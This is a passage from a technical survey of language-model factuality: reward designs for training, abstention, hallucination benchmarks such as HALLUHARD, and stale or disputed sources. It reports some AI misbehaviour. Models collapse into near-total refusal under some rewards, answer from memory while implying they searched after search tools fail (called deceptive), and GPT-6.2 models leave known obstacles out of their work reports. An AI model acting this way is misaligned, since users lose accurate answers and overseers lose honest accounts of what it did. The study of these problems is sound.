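KnowRL also rewards facts in the model's reasoning. A checker splits the reasoning into single facts and compares them with Wikipedia. If the final answer is wrong, the model gets back 1/15 of a point for each supported fact, up to one point. Ren and colleagues added this credit so that training would not punish sound reasoning too harshly when it ends in a wrong answer. The credit also makes guessing more attractive. With a credit of f, answering has a higher expected reward than declining to answer when the chance of being right is above (2 − f)/(3 − f), which falls from 67% with no credit to 50% with the full point. Because the credit counts supported facts without subtracting false ones, inventing facts alongside them does not lower the reward.

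A reward that strongly discourages guessing is risky when the model is rarely right. If the model has a 10% chance of answering each question correctly, an attempt earns an average of 3 × 0.1 − 1 = −0.7 and a refusal earns 1. Amatya and colleagues found that KnowRL training often ended in near-total refusal. When they skipped the supervised stage that normally comes first, the refusal rate rose from 7% in the first fifth of training to 97% in the last. The model also collapsed into refusal in every run that used the learning rate in the released code, which is ten times the published one.

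With the supervised stage and the published learning rate, the model went to the other extreme and refused only about 0.2% of the time, probably because its supervised examples all ended in correct answers, leaving hardly any refusals to reinforce. Amatya and colleagues also found a formatting error that hid part of the reasoning from the fact-checker and left two-fifths of the responses without any facts to score. Fixing it did not prevent the collapse, which they therefore attribute to the learning rate and the missing supervised stage.

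The smaller bonus of 0.1 gave steadier results. Before training, Qwen3-4B answered 2.7% of SimpleQA questions correctly, well below the 10% above which answering earns more reward than declining. After training, it declined about 85% of the questions. Its wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 13.0%, and its right answers fell to 1.8%. On TriviaQA, where it answered 33.7% correctly before training, it declined only about a quarter of the questions afterward. Its right answers rose to 45.4%, though the training data included questions from TriviaQA's training set.

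For long answers, the same study gives a reward of 1 only if the reference documents support every claim. It makes small deductions for bad formatting and thin content, and uses no KL penalty. False alarms should make this stricter rule hard to satisfy, and the answers did get much shorter. In biographies, Qwen3-4B's average number of claims fell from 16.6 to 8.0. The share of biographies that passed rose from 5.0% to 44.2%, but a refusal also counts as a pass, and human readers found that the model now refused about 30% of the questions.

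### Rewards that need no search during training

All of these rewards for long answers depend on documents during training. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* avoids this with its prepared lists of facts and its claim-scoring model. To build them, the researchers have the original model answer each question eight times, with settings that make the answers vary. Software extracts the claims and checks each against ten documents from a copy of Wikipedia. The supported claims, minus duplicates and trivia, become the list of facts for that question. The researchers train the scoring model on both the supported and the refuted claims.

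During reinforcement learning, a program compares each new answer with the checklist and marks every item as consistent, contradicted or missing. Two parts of the reward are

recall = consistent / (consistent + contradicted + missing)

and

precision = consistent / (consistent + contradicted).

If an answer gets six of ten items right, contradicts one and leaves out three, its recall is 0.60 and its precision is 0.86. The third component of the reward is the scoring model's average score for all the answer's claims. Smaller terms reward general quality and correct formatting and penalize excessive length.

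The basic version of the checklist reward gives an answer without claims 0 on all three main parts, so refusing is the model's worst option, whereas Binary RAR gives a refusal full marks. The checklist reward is therefore a poor fit for questions the model knows nothing about, but it guards well against evasive answers. In tests on Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, it gave the best balance of precision and recall, while rewards based on FActScore alone raised precision but lowered recall.

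The checklist can contain only facts that appear in at least one of eight answers from the original model. A fact that appears in 10% of the model's answers has a 57% chance of being included. The method is therefore designed to make a model more reliably produce facts it has already learned, and its developers don't expect it to teach new ones.

### Training a model to mark its own doubts

*Only Say What You Know* (May 2026) introduced calibration-aware generation, which needs no reinforcement learning. The method trains a model on reasoning whose steps VeriScore has labelled as reliable or unreliable, and on answers that use only the reliable steps. A step counts as reliable if the search results support more than a certain share of its claims. The best cutoff for that share is the same as for removing a claim from a draft, F/(F + T), where F is the harm of a false statement and T the value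 of a true one.

The paper proves that if the score is never off by more than ε, each wrong decision loses at most (F + T) · ε. With F = 3, T = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is at most 0.4 per step. In practice ε may be large, because VeriScore rejects many claims that people can find support for.

GPT-5 rewrites the answers for training. In a sample of 1,000, this raised the share of supported claims from 67.8% to 79.8%. GPT-5 also checked the rewritten answers and found that 96% contained only material from the original reasoning or answer.

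Training on this material raised Qwen3-8B's precision from 60.2% to 70.8% but lowered its recall from 79.4% to 73.1%. A further stage, in which the 14-billion-parameter version corrected the smaller model's attempts word by word, brought recall back to 76.8% and lowered precision by about one point. Answers became about 60% shorter while the reasoning shrank by only 12%, so the model still considered nearly as much material but used less of it. Refusing whole questions worked far worse for long answers, cutting the combined score for precision and recall from 65.6 to 30.2, because a refused question adds nothing to the score.

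Both the labels and the rewritten answers improved the results. On the same combined score, Qwen3-14B rose from 67.5 to 68.0 with labels alone, 69.7 with rewritten answers alone and 73.1 with both.

### Verifying or holding back

A person who verifies a statement compares it with something outside their own memory. None of these models could do that in the tests above, because they had no search tool. They could still learn a weaker kind of checking, noticing that an answer is wrong and finding the right one, which would raise the number of right answers. A model that only learned to say less would instead lose right and wrong answers at the same rate.

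Chen and colleagues' results for short questions allow a direct test. The table shows the outcomes for Qwen3-8B, calculated from their reported error rates, abstention rates and accuracy on attempted questions.

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before | 20.4% | 71.2% | 8.4% |
| PopQA, after | 18.0% | 26.8% | 55.2% |
| GPQA, before | 48.8% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPQA, after | 44.2% | 28.3% | 27.5% |

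On PopQA, the model avoided about 18 wrong answers for every right one it lost. If it had abstained at random, its right answers would have fallen to about 10%, so it had clearly become better at using some signal of its own uncertainty. On GPQA the ratio was lower, at nearly five to one.

Chen and colleagues then required the model to answer every question. Its accuracy on PopQA was 20.2% before training and 20.6% after, and on GPQA it went from 48.2% to 48.8%. Training had erased no knowledge and added almost none. If the model had learned to replace wrong answers with right ones, these scores should have risen more, so on short questions it is best described as having learned when not to answer.

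The model also didn't abstain often enough. Of the PopQA questions it chose to answer, it got 60% wrong. If a right answer added one point, a wrong answer subtracted one and an abstention scored zero, it would average −0.09 per question. That is far better than the original model's −0.51 but worse than the zero a program would get by always abstaining.

The evidence from long answers is more mixed. The biographies show selective omission, since most false claims are gone and correct ones are nearly unchanged. But in one example, Qwen3-8B dropped errors about Connecticut and Rhode Island and added relevant examples of states named after royalty. Here the model did more than omit errors, though it may only have recalled better-known facts in place of doubtful ones.

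Holding back can also remove more true claims than false ones when most of the original claims are true. With the rule in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Qwen3-4B's answers to LongFact questions went from an average of 22.6 claims, 89.9% of them correct, to 14.7 claims, 97.3% of them correct. The average answer lost about six true claims and two false ones. Another model in the study became more cautious early in training, before it gave more right answers. Its wrong answers on TriviaQA fell steeply in the first 40 steps, and its right answers rose noticeably only after that.

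Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim for verification, in the later version of *KnowRL*. They report that wrong answers on SimpleQA fell by about 20 percentage points for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, and conclude from tests on other tasks that it learned "a generalizable verification behavior". But the 2025 version of the paper reports that, when the same model gave an answer, it was right only 1.9% of the time before training and 4.6% after. Amatya and colleagues reproduced this gain with the released model. Right answers are too rare to explain a 20-point drop, so most of it must come from the model abstaining more often.

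The 2025 experiments also cast doubt on how much the fact-checking contributed. With the supervised stage and only a reward for correct formatting, accuracy on answered questions reached 3.7%, about two-thirds of the way to the full method's 4.6%. Adding only the reward for supported facts raised it to 6.2%, more than the full method, so the fact reward may have helped. For a second model, however, the full method lowered accuracy from 5.2% to 4.6%.

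Calibration-aware generation provides better evidence of an internal check. The researchers flipped some of the model's reliability labels before it wrote its answer. Marking unreliable steps as reliable made answers longer, and marking reliable steps as unreliable made them shorter, so the labels influenced what the model wrote. The labels also separated true steps from false ones better than an untrained model of the same size could. But the model estimates each label from its own weights, so it can label a falsehood reliable if it has learned that falsehood thoroughly.

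Retrieved documents helped the model far more where it lacked knowledge. On biographies, Qwen3-8B's combined score rose from 39.9 to 49.7 with calibration-aware training alone, to 84.4 with documents alone, and to 86.5 with both. On FAVA, a set of more general questions, documents added only 2 points to the original score of 71.2, about the same as training did.

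## Errors that remain when the model can search

The number of errors that remain after a search depends heavily on what the user asks for. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5-thinking, a reasoning model from August 2025, answered 55% of SimpleQA's short questions correctly and 40% incorrectly without web access. Fan and colleagues' paper on HALLUHARD quotes a score of 95.1% correct for the same model with web search. About 3% of SimpleQA's questions are thought to contain mistakes, so a model that can search has little room left to improve on this benchmark.

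HALLUHARD, released in February 2026, is much harder. The best system had an average hallucination rate of 30.2% with search and 60.0% without.

Without search, the GPT-5 family's error rate can be as low as about 1% on LongFact, a set of requests for detailed answers, while GPT-5-thinking averaged 64.8% on HALLUHARD. Long answers alone don't explain the difference. LongFact's requests cover well-documented subjects, and OpenAI's test on it counted a claim as correct if it was true, whatever its source. On HALLUHARD, the model must cite a source for each factual claim, and the claim fails if that source doesn't support it. HALLUHARD's questions are also more obscure, and half of its research questions come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations.

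### What search changed on HALLUHARD

Each HALLUHARD conversation has three turns. The model answers an opening question, and a second model then writes two follow-up questions based on the conversation so far. Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions each for law, research and medicine, and checked up to five claims per answer. For coding, they used all 200 questions and counted the share of answers with at least one invented package, function or argument, such as the nonexistent function `pandas.read_jsonl`.

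| | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research questions | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Coding | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

On research and medical questions, search lowered the rate by about a third for GPT-5.2 and two-thirds for Opus 4.5. But it didn't help GPT-5.2 on legal cases or Opus 4.5 on coding, where the rate rose slightly, though this could be chance. The averages don't show this difference. Most of the legal questions come from a 2025 study of commercial legal research tools by Magesh and colleagues at Stanford. Some are bar exam questions, such as whether a court should admit a witness's account of what a defendant said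 the night before a crime. These may depend more on applying a familiar rule than on finding a document.

The 30% figure is the better of only two results with search. Fan and colleagues left out Gemini with search because their judge couldn't open the links it returned, and the open models had no built-in search. Without search, the models still had to cite sources from memory, so the 60% figure partly measures how badly they remember references.

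The two kinds of grounding failed at very different rates. Fan and colleagues report the share of research claims that failed on the reference and the share that failed overall. Subtracting one from the other gives the share that cited a real, correctly described work for something it didn't support:

| Research questions | Reference failed | Reference sound, content unsupported | Both sound |
|---|---|---|---|
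| GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |

With search, both models cited far fewer false references. This drop accounts for nearly all of GPT-5.2's improvement, but for almost half of its claims, the model still cited a real source that didn't support the claim. A developer who checked only whether the references existed and were correctly described would have measured GPT-5.2's failure rate as 6.4% instead of 52.6%.

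The difference between the two models' error rates may come partly from the sources they found. Opus 4.5, which had the lower rate, cited encyclopedic sources much more often than GPT-5.2, which more often found research papers. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open directly from search results. The judge could open them, so it compared some claims with text that the model had never seen. Giving both models the same full texts would show whether Opus 4.5 also reads more carefully.

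A claim marked unsupported on HALLUHARD may still be true. The judge fails a claim if the source supports only part of it, and it fails a reference if any detail in the citation is wrong. But if the judge can't open a source for technical reasons, the claim doesn't count as a hallucination. The judge also disagreed with human annotators on about 12% of content verdicts. If it wrongly failed 12% of supported claims and wrongly passed 12% of unsupported ones, the true rate of content failures with search would be about 23% for Opus 4.5 instead of the measured 29.5%, and about 52% for GPT-5.2, almost the same as measured.

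The benchmark also doesn't measure how complete an answer is. It checks a fixed number of claims per answer, which Fan and colleagues argue keeps the comparison fair between models that write a lot and models that write little. This stops long answers from dominating the average, but the rate, like factual precision, still favours a few safe claims over many useful ones. Someone testing their own system should also record whether each answer is correct and how much of the question it covers, because a faithful summary of an irrelevant document can pass a grounding test without helping the user.

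### Errors that carry over to the next answer

Hallucination rates rose over the three turns of the legal, research and medical conversations. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own earlier mistakes, since each new prompt includes the whole conversation. They counted the incorrect references in the first answers to research questions and checked how many came back later:

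| | Incorrect at first | Repeated later | Share repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 34 | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 152 | 19 | 12.5% |
| GPT-5-thinking | 223 | 21 | 9.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 | 3.9% |

Some errors clearly persist, but these counts don't show that those errors cause the increase. The follow-up questions may be harder. They also differ between models, because the second model writes them in response to each model's answers.

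In coding, the rate fell as the conversation went on. Fan and colleagues found that these conversations tended to start with a broad request to build something and then narrow to fixing one function, which left the model less room to make things up. In research, narrower questions could instead raise the rate, because the finer details appear only in the full text of a paper.

A developer can test for carried-over errors by asking the same follow-up question twice, once after the model's original answer and once after a corrected version of it. If the model makes fewer errors after the corrected version, the earlier mistakes were contributing to the later ones. The system could then check the references in each answer before adding it to the conversation history.

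### Finding the cause of a wrong answer

A wrong answer doesn't reveal whether the search failed or the model misused what it found. Developers can find out by asking the same questions several times and changing only the text that the model receives:

| What the model receives | What errors point to |
|---|---|
| No documents | Gaps in parametric knowledge (the baseline) |
| The system's own search results | Any of the causes below, or a document that the search never found |
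| Only the passages that contain the answer | Misreading or faulty reasoning |
| The same passages at different places in a long prompt | Evidence lost among other text, if accuracy depends on the position or length |
| The same passages with one fact changed | Reliance on parametric knowledge, if the model gives the original fact |
| Related passages without the answer | Guessing when the evidence is too thin |

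Evidence is sufficient when a careful reader could answer the question from it alone. Let s be the share of questions with sufficient evidence, e₁ the error rate on those questions and e₂ the error rate on the rest. The overall error rate is then

s · e₁ + (1 − s) · e₂.

Suppose the evidence is sufficient for 80% of questions, and the model gets 5% of those wrong and 40% of the others wrong. The overall error rate is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 12%, and two-thirds of the errors come from questions with insufficient evidence. If the model made no errors when the evidence was sufficient, the rate would fall by 4 percentage points. Teaching it to decline half of the questions it now gets wrong when the evidence is insufficient would reduce the rate by the same amount, and is probably easier.

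Even when the search finds the right document, the model may receive only a snippet or the opening lines, which can be too little evidence to answer the question. In the BrowseComp-Plus experiments, models still missed some questions when they had all the marked evidence, and better retrieval can't correct those errors.

A passage can also conflict with what the model learned in training. To test which the model relies on, a developer could change the date in a passage about Nvidia's founding from 1993 to 1991 and ask when the company was founded. A model that answers 1993 is relying on its weights, even if it cites the passage. The test works best on questions the model answers correctly without documents, since otherwise there may be no conflict. The changes should also be plausible, because a model would be right to reject a passage that dates Nvidia to 1893. Even with plausible changes,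 the best answer may be to report the disagreement.

Models can also overlook a passage even when there is no conflict, as Search-R1 sometimes did. Altering the passage would reveal this too, because the answer wouldn't change.

Long prompts make it harder to tell whether the model has missed a passage or misunderstood it. Retrieved tables can take up much of a prompt, and a conversation adds text with every turn. To isolate the effect of a long prompt, a developer can keep the relevant passages the same and vary only the unrelated text and the order of the passages. If accuracy falls as the prompt grows, sending the model fewer passages may help more than searching for more.

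The most common failure on HALLUHARD's research questions was attributing unsupported details to a real source. Fan and colleagues suggest that this happens because titles appear in many places online, while a paper's details usually appear only in its full text. They found a similar pattern in code, where models invented function calls more often than packages. Package names are repeated far more widely than the exact arguments of a function.

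A developer can look for details the model added by requiring an exact quotation for every claim, much as GopherCite did. A person or an automatic checker still has to decide whether each quotation supports the whole claim.

### Questions without an answer

A test made up only of answerable questions can't measure whether a model declines to answer when the documents it searches don't contain the answer. One way to create unanswerable questions is to remove the documents that contain the answers and leave related ones in place. The test then needs to measure how often the model declines these questions and how often it wrongly declines questions it could have answered. The second measurement is needed because a program that declined every question would get a perfect score on the first.

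A test of how models handle missing answers should include real but obscure subjects as well as invented ones. Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions, some about things that don't exist, such as the elevation of "Mount Everbriar", and others about little-known artworks and papers. In both art and research, models tended to abstain on the invented items and guess on the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a model has usually seen some trace of an obscure paper, but none of an invented title, and that this trace makes a guess seem worthwhile. A test that uses only invented names would therefore make a model look more cautious than it is.

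AbstentionBench tests whether models decline ambiguous, badly posed and unanswerable questions. GPT-5-thinking recognized only 53% of the questions it should have declined, and o3, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, recognized 44%.

When a search fails, the model can still write a fluent answer from memory, and the user may assume that it looked the facts up. OpenAI tested this in 2025 by disabling browsing tools or making them return error codes. It classified 61% of o3's responses as deceptive, compared with 11% of GPT-5-thinking's. OpenAI had trained GPT-5-thinking on similar tasks, rewarding it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. The lower rate shows that the training worked on this kind of failure, but it is weaker evidence about unfamiliar ones.

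OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar test called Broken Search Tool. The model gets a task that would normally need a search, but the search tool is unavailable. It fails if it doesn't acknowledge this in its final message. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, failed 10 times as often as GPT-6 Astra. On a slightly updated version of the test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed nearly 16 times as often as GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model in the new family. The smallest model improved less, with GPT-5.6 Luna failing nearly three times as often as GPT-6 Luna.

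These ratios show a large improvement but omit the absolute rates, which matter to anyone deploying the model. A tenfold fall could be from 50% to 5% or from 1% to 0.1%. OpenAI also ran the test without the standard instructions that its own products use to discourage deception. Developers can depend less on the model to report failed searches by having the software tell the user when a search has failed.

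### How many answers a test needs

Suppose one system makes an error in 10% of its answers and another in 15%. With 100 answers from each, the margin of error on the difference is about 9 percentage points, so the worse system could easily make fewer errors in the sample.

The number of answers needed from each system is

n = [1.96 · √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 · √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²,

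where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference between equally good systems to 5%. The 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For 10% and 15%, the formula gives (0.917 + 0.393)²/0.05², or about 686 answers from each system.

Other designs need different numbers:

| Test | Answers needed to tell 10% from 15% |
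|---|---|
| Two systems, different questions | About 690 each |
| Two systems, same questions, mostly shared errors | About 280 each |
| One system against a fixed limit of 10% | About 320 |
| Two systems, different questions, checker wrong 12% of the time | About 1,830 each |

Testing both systems on the same questions helps because many questions will be easy or hard for both. The second row assumes that both systems fail on 8% of the questions, the better one alone fails on 2%, and the worse one alone fails on 7%. The analysis can then focus on the 9% where they differ. Using the same questions is also the right way to compare one system with and without search.

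An imperfect checker makes the systems look more alike. If their true error rates are 10% and 15%, and the checker accepts 12% of faulty answers and flags 12% of good ones, the measured error rates are 19.6% and 23.4%. The difference shrinks from 5 points to 3.8, and both rates become noisier. To detect the difference as reliably as an accurate human would, the automatic checker has to grade more than two and a half times as many answers.

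Counting claims instead of answers can make a test seem larger than it is, because claims from the same conversation tend to succeed or fail together. If each conversation supplies m claims and the correlation between them is ρ, the test needs 1 + (m − 1) · ρ times as many claims to be as precise as a test with independent claims. HALLUHARD has up to 15 claims per conversation. At that maximum and an assumed correlation of 0.2, its 1,500 claims per subject give the same precision as about 395 independent ones. The margin of error around a rate of 30% would then be 4.5 points instead of 2.3.

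HALLUHARD's repeat runs suggest that this extra uncertainty is realistic. Fan and colleagues tested the open model GLM-4.7 at three settings of temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. Its rate on legal cases was 67.7% at the lowest setting, 64.6% at the middle one and 69.4% at the highest. The rate did not rise or fall steadily with temperature, so much of the variation may be chance.

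The amount of reasoning also affects the hallucination rate. On legal cases without search, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% with low effort, 33.5% with medium effort and 25.7% with high effort. Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at the three settings tested. It cited more sources as effort increased, which gave it more chances to make errors. Fortune (2026) noticed that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra reported the highest score from any effort setting. Choosing the best of several noisy results tends to overstate performance, so a developer should measure a model at the setting that users will get.

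### The strongest models in late 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its main factuality test for the model uses conversations in which users had flagged an error by an earlier OpenAI model. The test measures the share of new answers that contain any factual error and how often the model repeats the flagged error. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra makes substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and is significantly less likely to repeat the flagged ones. The improvement was greatest at the fastest settings, where the model does very little reasoning. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna also made substantially fewer errors than the models they replaced.

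These conversations are unusually likely to cause errors, and OpenAI warns that the rates don't describe ordinary use. The selection can also exaggerate the improvement between models. Suppose an old and a new model each get 35 of 100 questions wrong on average. On half of the questions, the old model errs 60% of the time and the new one 10%, and on the other half the rates are reversed. Users flag the old model's errors, about 30 from the first half and 5 from the second. If both models answer those 35 questions again, the old one gets 53% wrong and the new one 17%, even though they are equally accurate overall.

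The size of this effect in OpenAI's test depends on which models produced the flagged conversations and how similar those models are to GPT-5.6 Sol. Users also flag only the errors they notice. Few would check whether a cited paper contains the stated result, so the test probably includes too few of the content failures that dominate HALLUHARD.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-5 in 2025 are a better guide to everyday questions, though for older models. It used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, let the models browse and had another model with web access look for errors. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives the results:

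| | Claims with an error | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5-main (faster, less reasoning) | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

GPT-5-thinking gave nearly as many correct claims per answer as o3, so its lower error rate didn't come just from making fewer claims. These figures work out to about 0.3 wrong claims per answer for GPT-5-thinking and 1.1 for o3.

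The grader's accuracy is harder to judge. People agreed with it on 75% of the claims they checked, and OpenAI found that it tended to catch more errors than they did. But if the grader flagged 4.5% of a set of claims and people flagged fewer, the two could disagree on at most 9% of the set. The test set must therefore have contained a much larger share of doubtful claims than GPT-5-thinking's ordinary answers do, so the 25% disagreement can't be used to correct the table.

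The 4.5% is also consistent with the much higher rates on HALLUHARD. HALLUHARD includes requests for cited accounts of obscure papers, which most people don't ask a chatbot for. OpenAI's grader checked for factual errors, while HALLUHARD's judge also rejects true claims with the wrong source. A law firm or research group should expect its error rate to fall between the two, depending on how specialized its questions are.

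Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford told Fortune that OpenAI doesn't always properly explain in the GPT-6 Astra card how it ran its evaluations. For the flagged conversations, the written description omits the number of conversations and the method for deciding what counts as an error, so readers can't calculate a margin of error or tell how strict the grading was.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes developers who found the models unstable and more prone to hallucination despite their high benchmark scores. These complaints are weak evidence because they came in the first hours after the release, from people who chose to post, and didn't involve a fixed set of questions.

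OpenAI reported a related problem in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. In a research task, such an obstacle could be a paper that the model couldn't open. If the model leaves this out of its report, the reader has no reason to suspect that it never read the source it cites.

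## Sources that are wrong, outdated, disputed or planted

A model can report and cite a page accurately and still mislead the user because the page is wrong, and a checker that relies on the same page will approve the error.

### One old article, step by step

In 2025 the BBC asked Microsoft's Copilot, "Should I be worried about the bird flu". Copilot's answer included the claim that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. Its source, according to the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), was a BBC article from 2006. (The EBU is the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters.)

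Ordinary retrieval does little to prevent this. BM25 and embedding scores depend on a passage's words and meaning, not on when it was published, so an old article can easily outrank a new one. A checker would then extract the claim "A bird flu vaccine trial is under way in Oxford", find the same article and mark the claim as supported. The citation would also pass the tests for reference and content grounding.

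A training reward can make the error more common. Suppose a model writes eight answers, each with four other supported claims, and half of them also mention the trial. If the reward is F/(T + 1), where F of the T claims have support, the answers that mention the trial get 5/6 (0.833) and the others get 4/5 (0.800). GRPO scales this small gap into an advantage of +1 for mentioning the trial and −1 for leaving it out. A pass-or-fail reward would give all eight answers the same score, but if the checker had only the 2006 article, it could fail an answer that correctly said the trial had ended.

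The easiest fix is to put the date into the claim. The article can't support "A bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford in May 2025", so the verdict becomes inconclusive. A checker can add the date when it rewrites the claim to make sense on its own. The judging model also needs the publication date of each passage.

How old a source can be depends on the kind of fact. If a fact has a probability h of changing in any year, a statement that was true when published is still true t years later with probability

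(1 − h)^t.

For an office that changes hands about once every five years (h = 0.2), this drops below 0.75 after about 15 months. For a fact with h = 0.01, it takes more than 28 years. A single age limit for all pages would therefore discard many good sources or keep many stale ones.

### Outdated and over-general facts

The bird flu answer comes from the latest international study of chatbots by public broadcasters. Twenty-two organizations in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of four assistants in May and June 2025, in 14 languages. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers:

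| | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Gemini's citations account for much of the 45%. Without Gemini, the overall figure would be about 34%. The four assistants were almost equally accurate, with significant factual problems in 18% to 22% of answers.

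Outdated information was one of the most common factual problems. Weeks after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named him as the current pope, and Copilot's answer also gave the date of his death. 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had significant problems other than sourcing, compared with 14% of answers about where Elon Musk is from. The Finnish broadcaster Yle noticed that assistants often merged articles from different dates. Such an answer can be wrong even if each detail matches its source.

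These results describe models that are well over a year old. The assistants were also asked to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and the broadcasters' own journalists rated the answers. On the BBC's questions alone, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% in about six months. The EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) mentions plans to continue the research on a rolling basis, but the 2025 figures were still the ones in circulation in July 2026.

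More recent evidence comes from Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity. For the first report of its benchmark, published in October 2026, it asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* scores the answers on five criteria:

- factuality, or whether the claims are accurate and represent the evidence fairly
- transparency about sources and uncertainty
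- timeliness
- consistency over time and between different wordings of a question
- civic responsibility, which includes balance and not amplifying misinformation

Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods about sensitive subjects such as asylum support. But chatbots sometimes gave old figures as current or missed a change in policy. Several gave a single answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between its four nations. They were inconsistent about attributing claims to sources, and one chatbot abandoned a coherent answer.

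Accurate pages can lead to over-general answers. A page about prescription charges in England may correctly give a price per item without mentioning that prescriptions are free in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The consumer organization Which? found similar errors about travel. For example, ChatGPT said insurance was mandatory for visits to the Schengen area, but the requirement applies only to people travelling on a visa, and UK residents don't need one. A claim about a rule therefore has to specify a place and a group of people, as well as a date, before anyone can check it.

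Asking a model the same questions every day is a good way to measure its consistency. Asking 22 questions a day for 70 days would produce 1,540 answers per model, but these would cover only 22 subjects, so they would be much less useful for estimating how often a model is wrong on other subjects.

In an analysis published in August, Full Fact (2026) also asked chatbots about newer fake content and false claims circulating online, including AI-generated images and stories about wars. Several models gave misinformation both before and after Full Fact had written about the claims. Publishing a correction is therefore not enough, because the search must also find it and the model must rely on it rather than on pages that repeat the claim. Chatbots may have done better on civic questions because there are more reliable pages about long-standing public policies.

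### Disputed claims

On some claims, even professional fact-checkers differ. Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, compared ratings of politicians' statements by PolitiFact and the Washington Post's Fact Checker. Only about one statement in ten had ratings from both. On those, agreement measured by Cohen's κ was 0.52, where

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

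If chance alone would produce 30% agreement, a κ of 0.52 means that the two gave the same rating about 66% of the time.

*"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) found more agreement. It compared PolitiFact with Snopes and, after adjusting for small differences between ratings, found one conflict among 749 matching claims. The two studies are compatible if fact-checkers usually agree on whether a claim is broadly true or false but not on whether it is "half true" or "mostly true". Both studies cover only claims that two organizations chose to check, which may be clearer than most. A developer who trains a checker on such ratings should probably merge the middle grades, since much of the difference between them is noise.

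Other questions have no checkable answer. The answer to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" depends on what counts as a dictator. In the broadcasters' study, 40% of the assistants' answers to it had significant problems other than sourcing. A checker can verify who has called Orbán a dictator and what evidence they gave, but not which definition a reader should accept. Predictions and value judgements raise the same difficulty.

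Attributing an opinion helps only if the model chooses its sources well. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a satirical segment from the broadcaster as if it were news. It also relied on a Wikipedia page that attributed a claim to "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled article for it.

An answer can mislead even when every claim in it is true. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that got facts right but failed on context and judgement, in ways that subtly legitimized conspiracy theories. Factual precision can't measure this because it doesn't penalize omissions. The broadcasters rated context separately and found significant problems with it in 14% of answers.

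A checker can use a fourth verdict, "disputed", for claims on which good sources conflict. If the reward counts these claims as unsupported, the model learns to avoid controversial subjects, and if it counts them as supported, the model can choose a side without mentioning the other. A better rule would give credit only when the answer reports the disagreement.

### Who chooses the trusted sources

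A developer can restrict a checker to approved sources or let it search the open web. Approved sources keep out most planted pages and make each verdict easier to trace. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* calls a curated database the most promising current approach to automated fact-checking. It warns that the database must cover many subjects, stay up to date and deal with conflicting or incomplete evidence.

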